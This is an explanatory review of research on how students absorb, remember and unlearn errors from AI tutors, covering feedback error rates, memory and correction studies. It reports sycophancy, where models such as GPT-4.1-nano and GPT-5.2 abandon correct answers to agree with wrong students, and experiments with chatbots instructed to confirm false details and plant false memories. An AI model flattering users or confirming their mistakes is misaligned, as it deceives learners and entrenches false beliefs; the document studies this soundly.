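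A computer science student in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) wrote that a piece of code removed everything except text from a list, when in fact it removed the text. The AI tutor accepted this answer. The student noticed the error only when the tutor then showed some model answers, and dismissed the tutor's mistake as something to expect from an AI. Other students in the study also tended to excuse tutors' mistakes, especially when the tutor admitted and corrected them, whether they thought the tutor was a human or an AI.

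Herklotz and colleagues' list of common errors in the Munich mock exam gives a rough idea of how many were easy to spot and how many were convincing, though they did not count either kind. The largest group, 34 of the 167 faulty pieces of feedback, came from one exercise in which GPT-4 took its numbers from the wrong table. A student who had used the right table had a good chance of seeing the mistake. In another 14 cases, GPT-4 showed one formula for chi-squared, a measure of how far two variables are related, while explaining the steps of another. A careful reader could notice the mismatch, although a beginner might find it confusing.

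The clearest wrong or inadequate explanations of concepts were the eight about ordinal variables and six that blurred the difference between Pearson's and Spearman's correlation coefficients. These 14 were about one in 170 of the 2,389 pieces of feedback. In another 30, all from one exercise, GPT-4 treated a variable that recorded only whether a household had any children as the number of children. A beginner could easily have accepted that too, and including those cases raises the rate to about one in 54. The rate of errors likely to mislead a student without their noticing may therefore have been closer to 1% or 2% than to the overall 7%.

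Whether an error gets noticed also depends on the student. Someone confident about regression will dismiss feedback that 0.3021 euros should have been 30 cents, while someone less sure may look for a mistake that isn't there. Most of the faulty feedback went to students whose answers were wrong, so they had no right answer to defend. Student satisfaction doesn't reveal the problem either. In the end-of-course survey, 93% of respondents who had taken the mock exam rated the feedback as useful.

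An AI tutor can also mislead a pupil by failing to point out faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studied such cases among pupils on the Eedi mathematics site and found that AI models often failed to detect the misconception. The better of the two models tested, a large general one, had a detection accuracy of 84%, compared with 57% for a smaller model trained for the task, but it still raised about four false alarms for every real misconception it found. When the tutor misses a misconception, the pupil sees a correct answer and a tick, and has no reason to suspect a problem. A count of factual errors would also miss the case, because every sentence from the tutor may be true.

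User surveys give a distorted picture of which errors are common, because people can describe only the errors they caught. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students about AI mistakes they had seen. Nearly a quarter of the comments about particular problems concerned wrong or invented sources, which a student can discover with a quick search. Others mentioned code that looked right but didn't work. When the students explained how they recognised errors, many said that an answer seemed illogical or unexpected, but a wrong explanation that sounds plausible would not be caught this way. Of the comments about checking, 70% mentioned using another source and 30% mentioned going back to the same AI model, for example to ask how confident it was.

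### When the chatbot agrees with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Researchers attribute it largely to training, because companies adjust their models towards answers that people rate highly, and people often like to hear that they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the update had made the model too agreeable. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI traced the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

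Sycophantic errors are worse for a novice than the same number of random errors. Novices usually check an answer against what they already know. This can catch a random error, but it never catches a sycophantic one, which repeats a false idea they already hold.

*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) measured how much a student's guess changes a model's answer. Arvin gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, first without a hint and then with a short remark such as "Is it" followed by one of the options. The effect was largest in the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, which answered 68% of the questions correctly without a hint. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 points when the student mentioned a wrong one. At those extremes, a student who mentioned the right answer would have received a wrong one about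 17% of the time, and a student who mentioned a wrong answer would have received a wrong one about 47% of the time.

On one question, GPT-4.1-nano gave the correct option, B, a probability of 64% when the student offered no hint. When the student asked about C, the probability of C rose to 99%. When the student was wavering between A and D, the model chose D with near certainty.

Larger models were less likely to switch to an option that the student had mentioned. GPT-4o did so on 4.4% of questions and GPT-4.1 on 6.2%, compared with 18.8% for GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-4.1 was newer than GPT-4o, so sycophancy had not simply declined with each release. Arvin notes that some ChatGPT users without a subscription received answers from smaller models, so students who did not pay may have received more sycophantic answers.

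Some of this agreement may be reasonable. Arvin found that suggestions mostly had no effect when the models were already close to certain. When a model is uncertain, it can be sensible for it to treat a student's guess as evidence, so *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures conformity relative to the model's uncertainty. But the student cannot tell whether the agreement is reasonable. The models in Arvin's test could reply only with a letter, so a student would not have learned that the model was unsure. Models with room to reason might also have followed fewer of the wrong suggestions.

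Bo and colleagues tested how sycophantic chatbots affect people. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with a different chatbot. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's apparent misconceptions. The researchers instructed only one to be sycophantic. The other mostly corrected the misconceptions, though it had not been told to.

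Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program with the more corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% gain was not reliably greater than zero. Results varied widely between students, but the difference between the chatbots was statistically significant. The students asked both chatbots similar questions and followed their advice about equally often, but the sycophantic one gave worse advice. One student, who had spent several exchanges trying to fix irrelevant code, explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

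Before and after each task, students also rated how sure they were about twelve statements, half of them false. The corrective chatbot moved students' wrong beliefs towards the truth, while the sycophantic one left them roughly unchanged. So the main harm to students' understanding was a missed correction. This harm is awkward to count because the student already held the false belief before the conversation. An estimate of the false beliefs that AI adds should not treat such a belief as one the chatbot created.

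Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other. Twelve of these saw no difference, and five saw some difference but attributed it to features such as formatting or tone. On average, students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. Several blamed themselves for the poor results, and one thought the sycophantic chatbot had done badly because of uninformed questions. Frequent chatbot users' beliefs were somewhat less damaged, in line with Li's finding that experienced users reported more errors. However, frequent users were no better at noticing the sycophancy.

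Bo's sycophantic chatbot was deliberately extreme, and most commercial chatbots probably do less harm. The corrective chatbot was also unusual, because it received a list of the student's misconceptions. Correcting a student also does not always work. One student told the corrective chatbot that a model was not overfitting, ignored its correct reply that the model was, and later marked the chatbot down as unreliable.

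Later models can still give in under pressure. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a test built from 360 common misconceptions in six subjects, in which a simulated student resists correction. The student may appeal to their notes, ask the tutor not to say they are wrong, or defend the mistake with advanced terms that do not apply. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 both sometimes backed down. GPT-5.2 handled the misplaced jargon better than Claude did, but gave way more often to appeals to authority or feelings. The paper does not claim to show how often this happens in real lessons, where few students push so hard.

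They also accept that a good tutor is tactful and sometimes defers to a teacher's way of doing things, which makes sycophancy hard to recognise. A tutor that softens a correction can sound much like one that abandons it, and the two AI judges that scored the test sometimes disagreed about which had happened. The student, who wanted to be right, is even less able to tell.

A user who suspects this problem can leave their own guess out of the question, as in Arvin's test without hints. That works for looking up a fact but is harder with a tutor, whose job is to respond to what the student thinks.

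## How an unnoticed error is learned and remembered

People forget most of what they read, including the mistakes. A false statement becomes a lasting belief only if the reader accepts it, stores it and can still recall it months later. Psychologists studied these steps long before chatbots existed, using trivia questions, short stories and films of car accidents. AI researchers have since run their own experiments, but they have seldom retested people after more than a week.

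### Accepting a statement while reading it

In the early 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued that people accept a statement in the course of understanding it, and reject it only in a second step that takes effort. A tired or distracted reader may never reach it. Some later researchers doubt that acceptance is automatic. But even if it isn't, people who are reading for some other purpose seldom stop to judge whether each sentence is true, and that is enough to explain how they take in a chatbot's error.

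Research on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a statement as truer if one has seen it before, supports the weaker claim. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. When participants had only read the statements the first time, they later rated them 0.47 standard deviations truer than new ones. When they had judged the statements' truth the first time, the difference was 0.10, which may be no effect. One explanation Ye and colleagues consider is that people who only read a statement implicitly assume it is true. A student who has asked for an explanation of variance reads it in much the same way.

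A reader's existing knowledge also affects whether an error is learned. Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, asked Columbia University students general-knowledge questions. After each answer, a word appeared in red for two seconds, and the students had to learn it for a later test. In the third and fourth experiments, the word was sometimes the right answer and sometimes a plausible wrong one, and the students were not told which. When students had answered a question wrongly, they learned false words as readily as true ones. They recalled 62% of the false words and 65% of the true ones in the third experiment, and 54% and 53% in the fourth.

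Students who had answered correctly also remembered the false words, but mostly did not believe them. When Metcalfe and Eich finally asked for the factually correct answer, these students gave it 69% of the time in the third experiment and 87% in the fourth, compared with 99% and 95% when the red word had confirmed their answer. Knowing the answer therefore protected students well, but not completely. In Munich, most of the faulty feedback went to students who did not know the answer.

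After a wrong answer, students remembered the word shown in red better if they had been confident in their answer, whether that word was true or false. A pupil who is sure of a wrong answer may therefore remember the tutor's reply particularly well, even if the reply is also wrong.

These percentages do not measure how often people adopt an error as a belief. The students were told to learn the red words, whatever they thought of them, and each experiment took a single session.

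### False facts from stories and tests

People also pick up false facts without trying to. In the three experiments reported in *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003), participants read short stories that made claims about the real world, some of them false. They then used the stories to answer general-knowledge questions, and repeated false claims as well as true ones. Reading a story more than once strengthened the effect.

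These participants knew they were reading fiction, so they had more reason to be careful than a student reading a tutor's explanation. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), students relied on the stories just as much after a general warning that fiction contains errors. Simpler stories, which should have left them more attention for checking, made no difference either. Students repeated fewer errors when they had to press a key each time they spotted one, but they still repeated some. Li's learners had a similar reminder in the report button, and it was not enough either.

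Multiple-choice tests can teach errors because they show students several plausible wrong answers for each right one. Roediger and Marsh reported in 2005 that students who had taken a multiple-choice test did better on later open questions, but also gave more of the wrong options as answers. The problem grew with the number of wrong options on the first test. On balance, the test still helped them. An AI tutor that writes practice quizzes creates the same risk even if its answer key is perfect, at least when students don't find out which of their answers were wrong.

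### Forgetting where a fact came from

People can remember a fact and forget its source. Participants in the story experiments knew they were drawing on the stories, but reading the stories also made them more likely to think they had known the facts all along. This happened even with wrong answers that people rarely gave without reading the stories.

Something similar happens when people work with chatbots. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think up solutions to problems such as ocean plastic waste, and then to write a sentence about each idea. Participants did each step either alone or with a chatbot. About a week later, they recognised 86.9% of the solutions they had worked on, but correctly identified whether the idea had come from them or from the AI only 65.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

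Participants were worst at naming the source of ideas that came from the chatbot and that they had then written up themselves. Zindulka and colleagues estimate that participants named the right source for these ideas 37.7% of the time, so they usually took the chatbot's ideas for their own. They were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A student who puts a chatbot's explanation into their own words, as teachers often recommend, is doing much the same thing as participants who wrote up the chatbot's ideas.

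The comparison is not exact, because the study concerned authorship and planted no errors. People can probably claim an idea for cleaning up the ocean as their own more easily than a definition of an ordinal variable. The researchers also tested memory only once, so they could not measure whether people forget the source faster than the content.

An error is harder to trace when students forget where they learned it. Suppose a school discovers that its AI tutor has been confusing two correlation coefficients and tells its students. A student who remembers that their explanation came from the tutor can check it, but one who thinks it came from the textbook has no reason to.

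### How repetition makes a statement seem true

The usual explanation for the illusory truth effect is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign that it is true. This habit is sensible when most of what people hear is true, but repetition also makes false statements seem more true. Researchers have found the effect even in people who knew the right answer.

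Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, measured how long the effect lasts. They showed trivia statements to 608 people in Britain and analysed the ratings of 567. Participants first sorted the statements by topic, then rated the truth of repeated and new statements immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. On a scale from 1 to 7, repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The effect was present at all four times but shrank as the delay grew.

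The shrinkage is the opposite of what we might expect when people forget a statement's source. If they still find the statement familiar, they may credit it to a better source, which should make it seem truer as time passes. Henderson and colleagues found no such growth overall. Forgetting the source may still help an error survive, but it does not seem to strengthen beliefs on its own.

Ye and colleagues found that repeating a statement in different words increased its perceived truth at least as much as repeating it word for word, although few studies had tested this. A chatbot rarely phrases an explanation the same way twice, so most of its repeated errors are reworded. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions.

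A rare error that a student reads only once is not reinforced by repetition. But the student will see it again if the model makes the same mistake whenever the topic comes up, or if the student copies it into revision notes and reads them six times before the exam. A cluster of errors about one topic is therefore probably more dangerous than the same number of unrelated errors. The effect of repetition is modest, though. In Henderson's experiment, one repetition moved the average rating by less than half a point, and many of those ratings were near the middle of the scale, so people were a little less unsure rather than convinced.

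### Why a misconception outlasts a single fact

A student who has misunderstood statistical significance practises the mistake with every study they read, while a wrong date for a battle may go unused and be forgotten. In the story experiments, the effect after a week was strongest for facts that participants had also answered questions about in the first session. If using a wrong fact once helps to preserve it, a wrong idea that a student needs every week in a course should last much longer.

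The student also builds other beliefs on the error. In *Inferring facts from fiction*, Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012) wrote stories with pairs of references that readers could combine to reach a conclusion the story never stated. When the references were misleading, readers drew false conclusions and kept them. Correcting the original sentence might not remove such a conclusion, because the reader may no longer connect the two.

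There is some evidence that errors from an AI spread in a similar way. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants sorted pictures of made-up tissue samples into healthy and diseased, depending on whether dark or light cells were more common. In the second of three experiments, 100 of the 199 participants had help from a simulated AI that was right about most samples but always wrong about those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Once the AI was gone, these participants still misclassified 18% of such samples, compared with 5% for people who had never had its help. On new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where no answer was right, 58% of their answers were in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 43% of the other participants' answers.

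More than half of the assisted participants had noticed that the AI made errors. In the third experiment, participants still made the AI's mistake on 33% of the samples after losing its help, compared with 37% before. But the AI had repeated one mistake many times within a single session, and Vicente and Matute point out that some participants may have been slow to start looking carefully again. The experiments show that people can keep making a systematic error for a few minutes after the advice stops, but they do not test what happens when one answer in a thousand is wrong.

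How far a wrong idea spreads depends on how people organise what they know, and researchers on conceptual change disagree about that. Chi, whose studies of blood circulation appear earlier, and Stella Vosniadou think that learners often hold wrong but fairly coherent theories. Vosniadou studied how young children picture the Earth. A child who sees flat ground every day and then hears that the Earth is round may fit the new information into the old theory by imagining a hollow ball with people living on a flat floor inside it.

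Andrea diSessa thinks that most intuitive knowledge consists of small, loosely connected pieces. One is the idea that being closer to something makes its effect stronger. This is true of a campfire, but it can lead people to wrongly explain summer by saying that the Earth is nearer the Sun. In diSessa's view, a learner who gives that explanation may have no theory of the seasons. They may have made it up on the spot from an idea that usually works, and may give a different explanation tomorrow.

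The two accounts lead to different expectations about a single wrong explanation from an AI tutor. If learners have coherent theories, the effect depends mainly on whether the explanation fits them. When a tutor wrongly confirms that blood travels in a single loop, the student is likely to keep the error because it supports everything else they believe about the heart. If a wrong explanation clashes with the theory, the student will probably reinterpret it to fit or drop it, as often happens with correct explanations. The most durable errors would then be the ones that agree with common misconceptions, which are also the errors a sycophantic chatbot tends to make.

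If knowledge comes in pieces, a wrong explanation adds one more piece, and the student will use it in situations that resemble the original conversation. The student who heard that ordinal categories have no order might answer an exam question correctly because they remember the textbook's example, but then make the mistake in their thesis survey. A researcher who tested the belief with a single question could easily overestimate or underestimate how widely the student applies it. On this account, a correction may also fix the error in one setting but not in another.

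No one has properly tested either account with AI explanations, and both may be right about different subjects. Children have years of experience with the ground before anyone tells them about the shape of the Earth, but few people start a statistics course with a theory of ordinal variables. diSessa's account seems more likely to fit a beginner in a technical subject at first. After the course has built on a mistake for several weeks, the mistake may come to resemble one of Chi's coherent wrong models.

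### False memories from chatbots

The best-known experiments on AI and false beliefs concern memories of events. They build on the misinformation effect, in which false details that people hear after an event enter their memory of it. Loftus et al. (2025) review this research. Elizabeth Loftus has studied the effect for about fifty years and worked on both AI experiments described here.

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. A control group of 50 went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of which were misleading. One asked about a security camera where the robbers had dropped off the car, although they had arrived on foot. One group answered in an ordinary survey, another answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and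 a third answered a chatbot based on GPT-4 that commented on each answer. The researchers had instructed this last chatbot to confirm the false details and often to elaborate on them.

| Group | False memories immediately | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five planted details, so people in the last group falsely remembered about 1.8 of them on average. The scripted chatbot did not differ reliably from the survey, which suggests that a chat window alone makes little difference. The chatbot that agreed with people's mistakes produced reliably more false memories than either. It also contradicted people who were right. When one participant was unsure that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this did not match its records, and the participant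 later reported seeing a tattoo.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the false memories the chatbot induced remained constant after a week. The chatbot group's total did stay constant, but the control group's nearly doubled, perhaps partly because the first memory test had mentioned the false details. The gap between the two groups therefore fell from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4, so by this measure a bit less than two-thirds of the chatbot's extra effect remained. These figures come from group totals, not from tracking individual memories, so some people may have lost one false detail and gained another. Confidence in the false memories stayed higher in the chatbot group than in the control group.

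The second experiment used written information, which is closer to what students get from a chatbot. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and then either do nothing more, read an honest or misleading summary of it, or discuss it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot mixed false details with true ones. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that each group had 36 people and that the articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain.

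People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and remembered fewer of the article's real points. The effect of the misleading summary is less certain. The paper's abstract reports an increase in false memories, but Hedrih describes it as too small to rule out chance. The researchers tested memory only immediately afterwards, so they did not measure how long such memories last.

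Both chatbots were designed to mislead people. Chan's gave five false details in one conversation and defended them when people objected. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake may contradict itself two messages later or back down when the user questions it, which suggests that ordinary errors are less likely to last. But the witnesses had seen the robbery and could check the chatbot's claims against their memory. A novice has nothing comparable to check an explanation of correlation against, and this could make ordinary errors more likely to last. The 36.4% figure is therefore not a valid adoption share for ordinary errors, and there is no obvious way to adjust it. The experiment is a better guide to sycophancy, because a chatbot that confirms a user's mistake and adds details to it is doing roughly what Chan's did.

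### Errors that fade, and the missing follow-up

Many AI errors are probably forgotten. A pupil has no reason to remember after the lesson that LearnLM misstated their answer. A student is also likely to forget a false fact that they read once, are never asked about and never build on. The illusory truth effect shrinks over a month, which suggests the same. People do remember some isolated facts for decades without using them, as in Blackburn's Gulf Stream example, but they tell such stories because they are unusual.

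The fading is hard to measure. In *Debriefing works*, a study of fake news, people reported false memories for 12% of invented stories at first and 7.25% at a follow-up, but the researchers had told them in between that the stories were false. The rate also fell for invented stories that were new to them, so participants had probably become more cautious rather than forgetful.

No published study appears to have followed beliefs from ordinary AI errors over weeks or months. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) analyse four examples of how using AI changes what people do later without it. In one, medical trainees repeated an AI's systematic error when working without it, but did slightly better on cases the AI had got right. The only example with a two-month follow-up concerns AI dialogues that corrected people's misconceptions.

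Other long-term studies follow corrections. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tracked people for four weeks while a chatbot helped them tell true information from false. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) tested people's strongest misconceptions about psychology ten days and two months after a conversation with an AI. At each follow-up, people whose conversation had not addressed the misconception held it more strongly than people who had received a correction. This fits the idea that misconceptions do not simply fade if left alone, but these people already held theirs before the conversation and had not learned them from a chatbot.

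Researchers could do the missing study without planting errors. They could keep an AI tutor's messages from a large course, find the faulty explanations a few months later, and test the students who read them alongside classmates who received a sound explanation of the same exercise. The Munich study had only eight students with the muddled account of ordinal variables, which is far too few, but a tutor with a hundred thousand users would supply enough. The researchers could test each belief properly only once, because they would then have to tell the students that it was wrong.

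## How well correction removes a false belief

A teacher may later correct a student who learned from a chatbot that ordinal categories have no order. The correction usually helps, but people can accept a correction, remember it, and still reason as if the false claim were true. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect and have studied it since the 1980s, mostly with a story about a fire.

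### The warehouse fire

Wilkes and Leatherbarrow wrote the story for a 1988 study, and Johnson and Seifert made it the standard test in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Their earlier conference paper, *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), describes the basic experiment. Sixty-four University of Michigan students read 13 short messages, one to a page, about a fire in a stationery warehouse. For two of the three groups, the fifth message said a cupboard contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders, and a later message from a police investigator said the cupboard had been empty. One group read this correction on the next page, and the other read it seven pages later. The third group read from the start that the cupboard was empty.

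The students then wrote a summary, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and answered questions. Some questions required them to draw their own conclusions about, for example, what had caused the toxic fumes or why an insurer might refuse to pay. Students who had never read about the paint and gas referred to them 1.0 times on average. Students who had read about them and then read the correction did so 2.7 times if the correction came late and 3.5 times if it came immediately. Yet more than 90% of the students in both corrected groups remembered the correction, and leaving out those who didn't did not change the pattern.

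Students who read the correction on the very next page still used the false claim at least as often as those who read it later. They had almost no time to draw conclusions from the claim before it was corrected, so they must have drawn new ones after learning it was false, rather than just failing to revise old ones. A chatbot that corrects itself in its next message may therefore still leave the user believing some of the error.

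People can leave a claim out of their answer to a direct question and still rely on it elsewhere. In the first experiment in Johnson and Seifert's *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), 64.5% of students referred to the paint or gas at least once as if it had been there, but only 13.1% named it when asked what was responsible for the fire. Both figures include students who never read a correction, so they don't measure how well the correction worked.

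The original 1994 effect was very large, at about 1.5 standard deviations. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers and confirmed that the effect occurs, but their sample was too small to estimate its size well.

### Two explanations

One explanation is that students remember both the false claim and the correction, but the correction doesn't come to mind when they answer other questions. A question about toxic fumes may remind them of the paint but not the police message, even if they remember that message when asked about it directly.

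The other explanation is that the correction leaves a gap in the student's account of the fire. Paint and gas would explain the fumes, the explosions and the heat. A student who learns that the cupboard was empty has nothing else to explain them, and so goes back to the paint and gas.

Johnson and Seifert's 1993 experiments support the gap explanation. In the first, some students read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Most could recall this afterwards, but on average they gave only 1.13 answers that blamed such materials for the fire. Students who read that the materials were in the cupboard averaged 3.40 such answers if they had read a correction and 3.88 if they hadn't. Remembering the paint and gas was therefore not enough to make students blame them, and students did so mainly when the materials could explain the fire.

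In the second experiment, some students read both the correction and a statement that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags, which suggested arson. The table gives the average number of answers per student.

| What students read | Answers blaming paint and gas | Direct references to paint or gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never corrected | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a plain correction | 4.14 | 3.71 |
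| Paint and gas, then a correction with evidence of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Only the evidence of arson | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The plain correction had almost no effect. A correction that also gave another cause removed about three-quarters of the extra answers that blamed paint and gas, though students still mentioned the materials nearly as often as before.

In a later online experiment, Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, gave the same story to 78 Americans. The plain correction clearly reduced references to the paint and gas, and adding the arson evidence did not clearly reduce them further. The groups had only 21 to 32 people each, so offering an alternative cause such as arson may still help, but the result suggests that plain corrections are not always as weak as they were in Michigan.

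Both explanations may be right, but they have different implications for a student who got a false belief from an AI tutor. If the gap is the main problem, corrections in a course should work better than the one in the fire story, because they usually fill the gap. A teacher who corrects the belief that ordinal categories are unordered will normally explain what the order means. If retrieval is the main problem, even a good correction will lose its effect as the student forgets it. The student may then return to the old explanation in situations that don't bring the correction to mind, such as choosing a method for a thesis.

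Explaining how an error came about seems to add little to a correction. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, gave 365 people the fire story as a series of social media posts. Among those who read a correction, some read it alone, some also read that the false claim had been an honest mistake, and others also read that it had been a lie. All three kinds of correction reduced references to the paint and gas, but there was no evidence that either explanation helped further. A chatbot's explanation of its error is probably less useful than the right answer.

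*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that giving people a detailed warning about the continued influence effect at the outset made them rely less on retracted information, though they still relied on it to some extent.

### How much corrections achieve on average

Meta-analyses are more encouraging than the Michigan experiments. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) cites one by Walter and Murphy (2018), in which corrections had a large average effect (0.82 standard deviations) on belief in false claims.

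Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants to measure how much influence a false claim keeps after it is corrected. They found an average correlation of 0.05 between exposure to the claim and later answers, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small fraction of the 1994 effect. The average correction therefore removes most of a false claim's influence, at least on the measures researchers used.

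However, the same analysis found that corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, or when time had passed before the correction. All three conditions can apply to a student who trusts an AI tutor. The student may use the false explanation for weeks before anyone notices the error, if anyone does.

The main evidence from education concerns refutation texts, which state a false idea, say that it is false and explain why. Schroeder and Kucera (2022) combined 44 comparisons covering 3,869 learners and found that refutation texts improved learning by 0.41 standard deviations compared with other ways of teaching the material. The average reader of a refutation text would do better than about two-thirds of the learners in the comparison groups. Many of those groups also received the correct information, so the 0.41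 mostly measures what a refutation adds to good teaching and is not directly comparable with Walter and Murphy's 0.82.

A refutation has to repeat the false idea, which could make that idea more familiar. The repetition seems to help people who already hold the idea. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) cite earlier work in which corrections that repeated the false claim worked better than corrections that avoided it. The risk is greater for people who have never met the claim. Laurent and colleagues describe two of Connor Desai and Reimers's online experiments in which some people read only the correction, which said that a cupboard reportedly containing paint and gas had been empty. These people referred to the paint and gas about as often as people who had read the false claim first. Connor Desai and Reimers think the correction gave them the idea. Laurent and colleagues reply that the correction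 may simply have worked, so that both groups mentioned paint and gas only as often as people would by guessing. Until someone settles this, a school that finds an error in its AI tutor has some reason to correct only the students who saw it rather than the whole year group.

### Confident errors

For simple facts, people who are sure of a false belief are easier to correct than people who are guessing. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, and then told them the right answers. On a later test, people were more likely to have corrected the errors they had been confident about.

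The usual explanation is that people are surprised to discover they were wrong about something they felt sure of, so they pay more attention to the right answer. The red-word experiments by Metcalfe and Eich, described earlier, fit this explanation. A student who trusts an AI tutor may be confident in its errors, so the teacher's feedback could surprise the student and draw more attention to the right answer.

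Another possible reason is that people tend to be confident about subjects they know well, so they have related knowledge to connect the right answer to. A beginner whose confidence comes from a chatbot's fluent explanation may be just as surprised by a correction as an expert, but have much less knowledge to connect it to.

Hypercorrection also wears off for some errors. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) gave people the correct answers to science questions and retested half of them a week later. Errors made with high confidence were still more likely to have been corrected than errors made with low confidence. But when people forgot the correct answer, they were more likely to repeat their original error if they had been confident in it.

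### Corrected beliefs can return

In *The role of familiarity in correcting inaccurate information* (2017), Briony Swire (now Swire-Thompson), Ullrich Ecker and Stephan Lewandowsky found that belief in common myths also fell sharply after a correction and then partly recovered. Participants rated their belief in a mixture of myths and facts, were told which were which, and rated the statements again either straight away or up to three weeks later. More detailed explanations changed beliefs for longer, and people over 65 had more trouble retaining the correction.

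*Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson and colleagues, 2023) later found that people tended to return to a false belief when they forgot it had been corrected. This supports the retrieval explanation. It also suggests that reminding people of a correction is worthwhile, especially if they will need the idea again.

Some false ideas remain in memory even when people no longer believe them. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012), in *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*, asked 150 university students to judge 200 scientific statements as quickly as they could. Some true statements, such as "the Moon goes around the Earth," also fit intuition. Others, such as "the Earth goes around the Sun," clashed with what young children tend to believe. Students were slower and less accurate on the second kind. They had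 known the right answers for years, but apparently still had to hold back their earlier beliefs.

The students had a good scientific education but were not professional scientists. They had held these intuitions throughout childhood, whereas a student may have read an AI tutor's mistake only once, so an ordinary AI error is likely to leave a weaker trace. The finding matters more for misconceptions that a student already had and a sycophantic chatbot confirmed. After a correction, a student may answer correctly in an unhurried test but still make the old mistake under time pressure in an exam.

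### AI corrections of long-held myths

A chatbot can also correct a false belief, and it can adapt its argument to the reasons a person gives. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, by Corbett and Tangen of the University of Queensland, compares this kind of correction with reading. The 375 participants rated their belief in 16 myths about psychology, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, and explained why they believed the one they rated highest. One group then exchanged three rounds of messages with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been given their explanations and told to change their minds. Another group read a textbook-style passage on the same myth. The third chatted with the AI about an unrelated subject, such as cats versus dogs.

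The table shows average belief on a scale from 0 to 100 for the people who completed every test.

| Group | Before | Just after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook-style passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| AI conversation about something else | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

After adjusting for initial belief, the AI group's belief was 9.8 points lower than the textbook group's immediately afterwards, 12.2 points lower at ten days and 8.1 points lower at two months. The two-month difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about 1 point in the textbook's favour to 17 in the AI's. Corbett and Tangen conclude that the two methods converged, but the gap hardly changed between the first test and the last, and the interval is too wide to show whether the AI kept its advantage.

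The chatbot's advantage may also have little to do with conversation. The chatbot directly challenged the person's own belief, while the textbook passages addressed the myths only indirectly, through accurate explanations. Its immediate advantage was about 0.3 standard deviations, no more than the average advantage of refutation texts over other teaching. A fairer test would give the textbook group a passage that stated the myth and refuted it.

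Both methods left many people unconvinced. Two months after the AI conversation, average belief was still 57, on the "true" side of the scale. The difference in belief between these people and those who had discussed something else shrank from 33 points to 18. Corrected beliefs rose again by about five points, but about two-thirds of the change came from the comparison group, whose belief fell without any correction. Their first ratings may have been unusually high because the researchers picked each person's strongest myth, and repeated questions may have made them doubt it.

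Correcting one myth did not reduce belief in the others. A student who learns that an AI tutor was wrong about ordinal variables will probably still believe what it told them about correlation.

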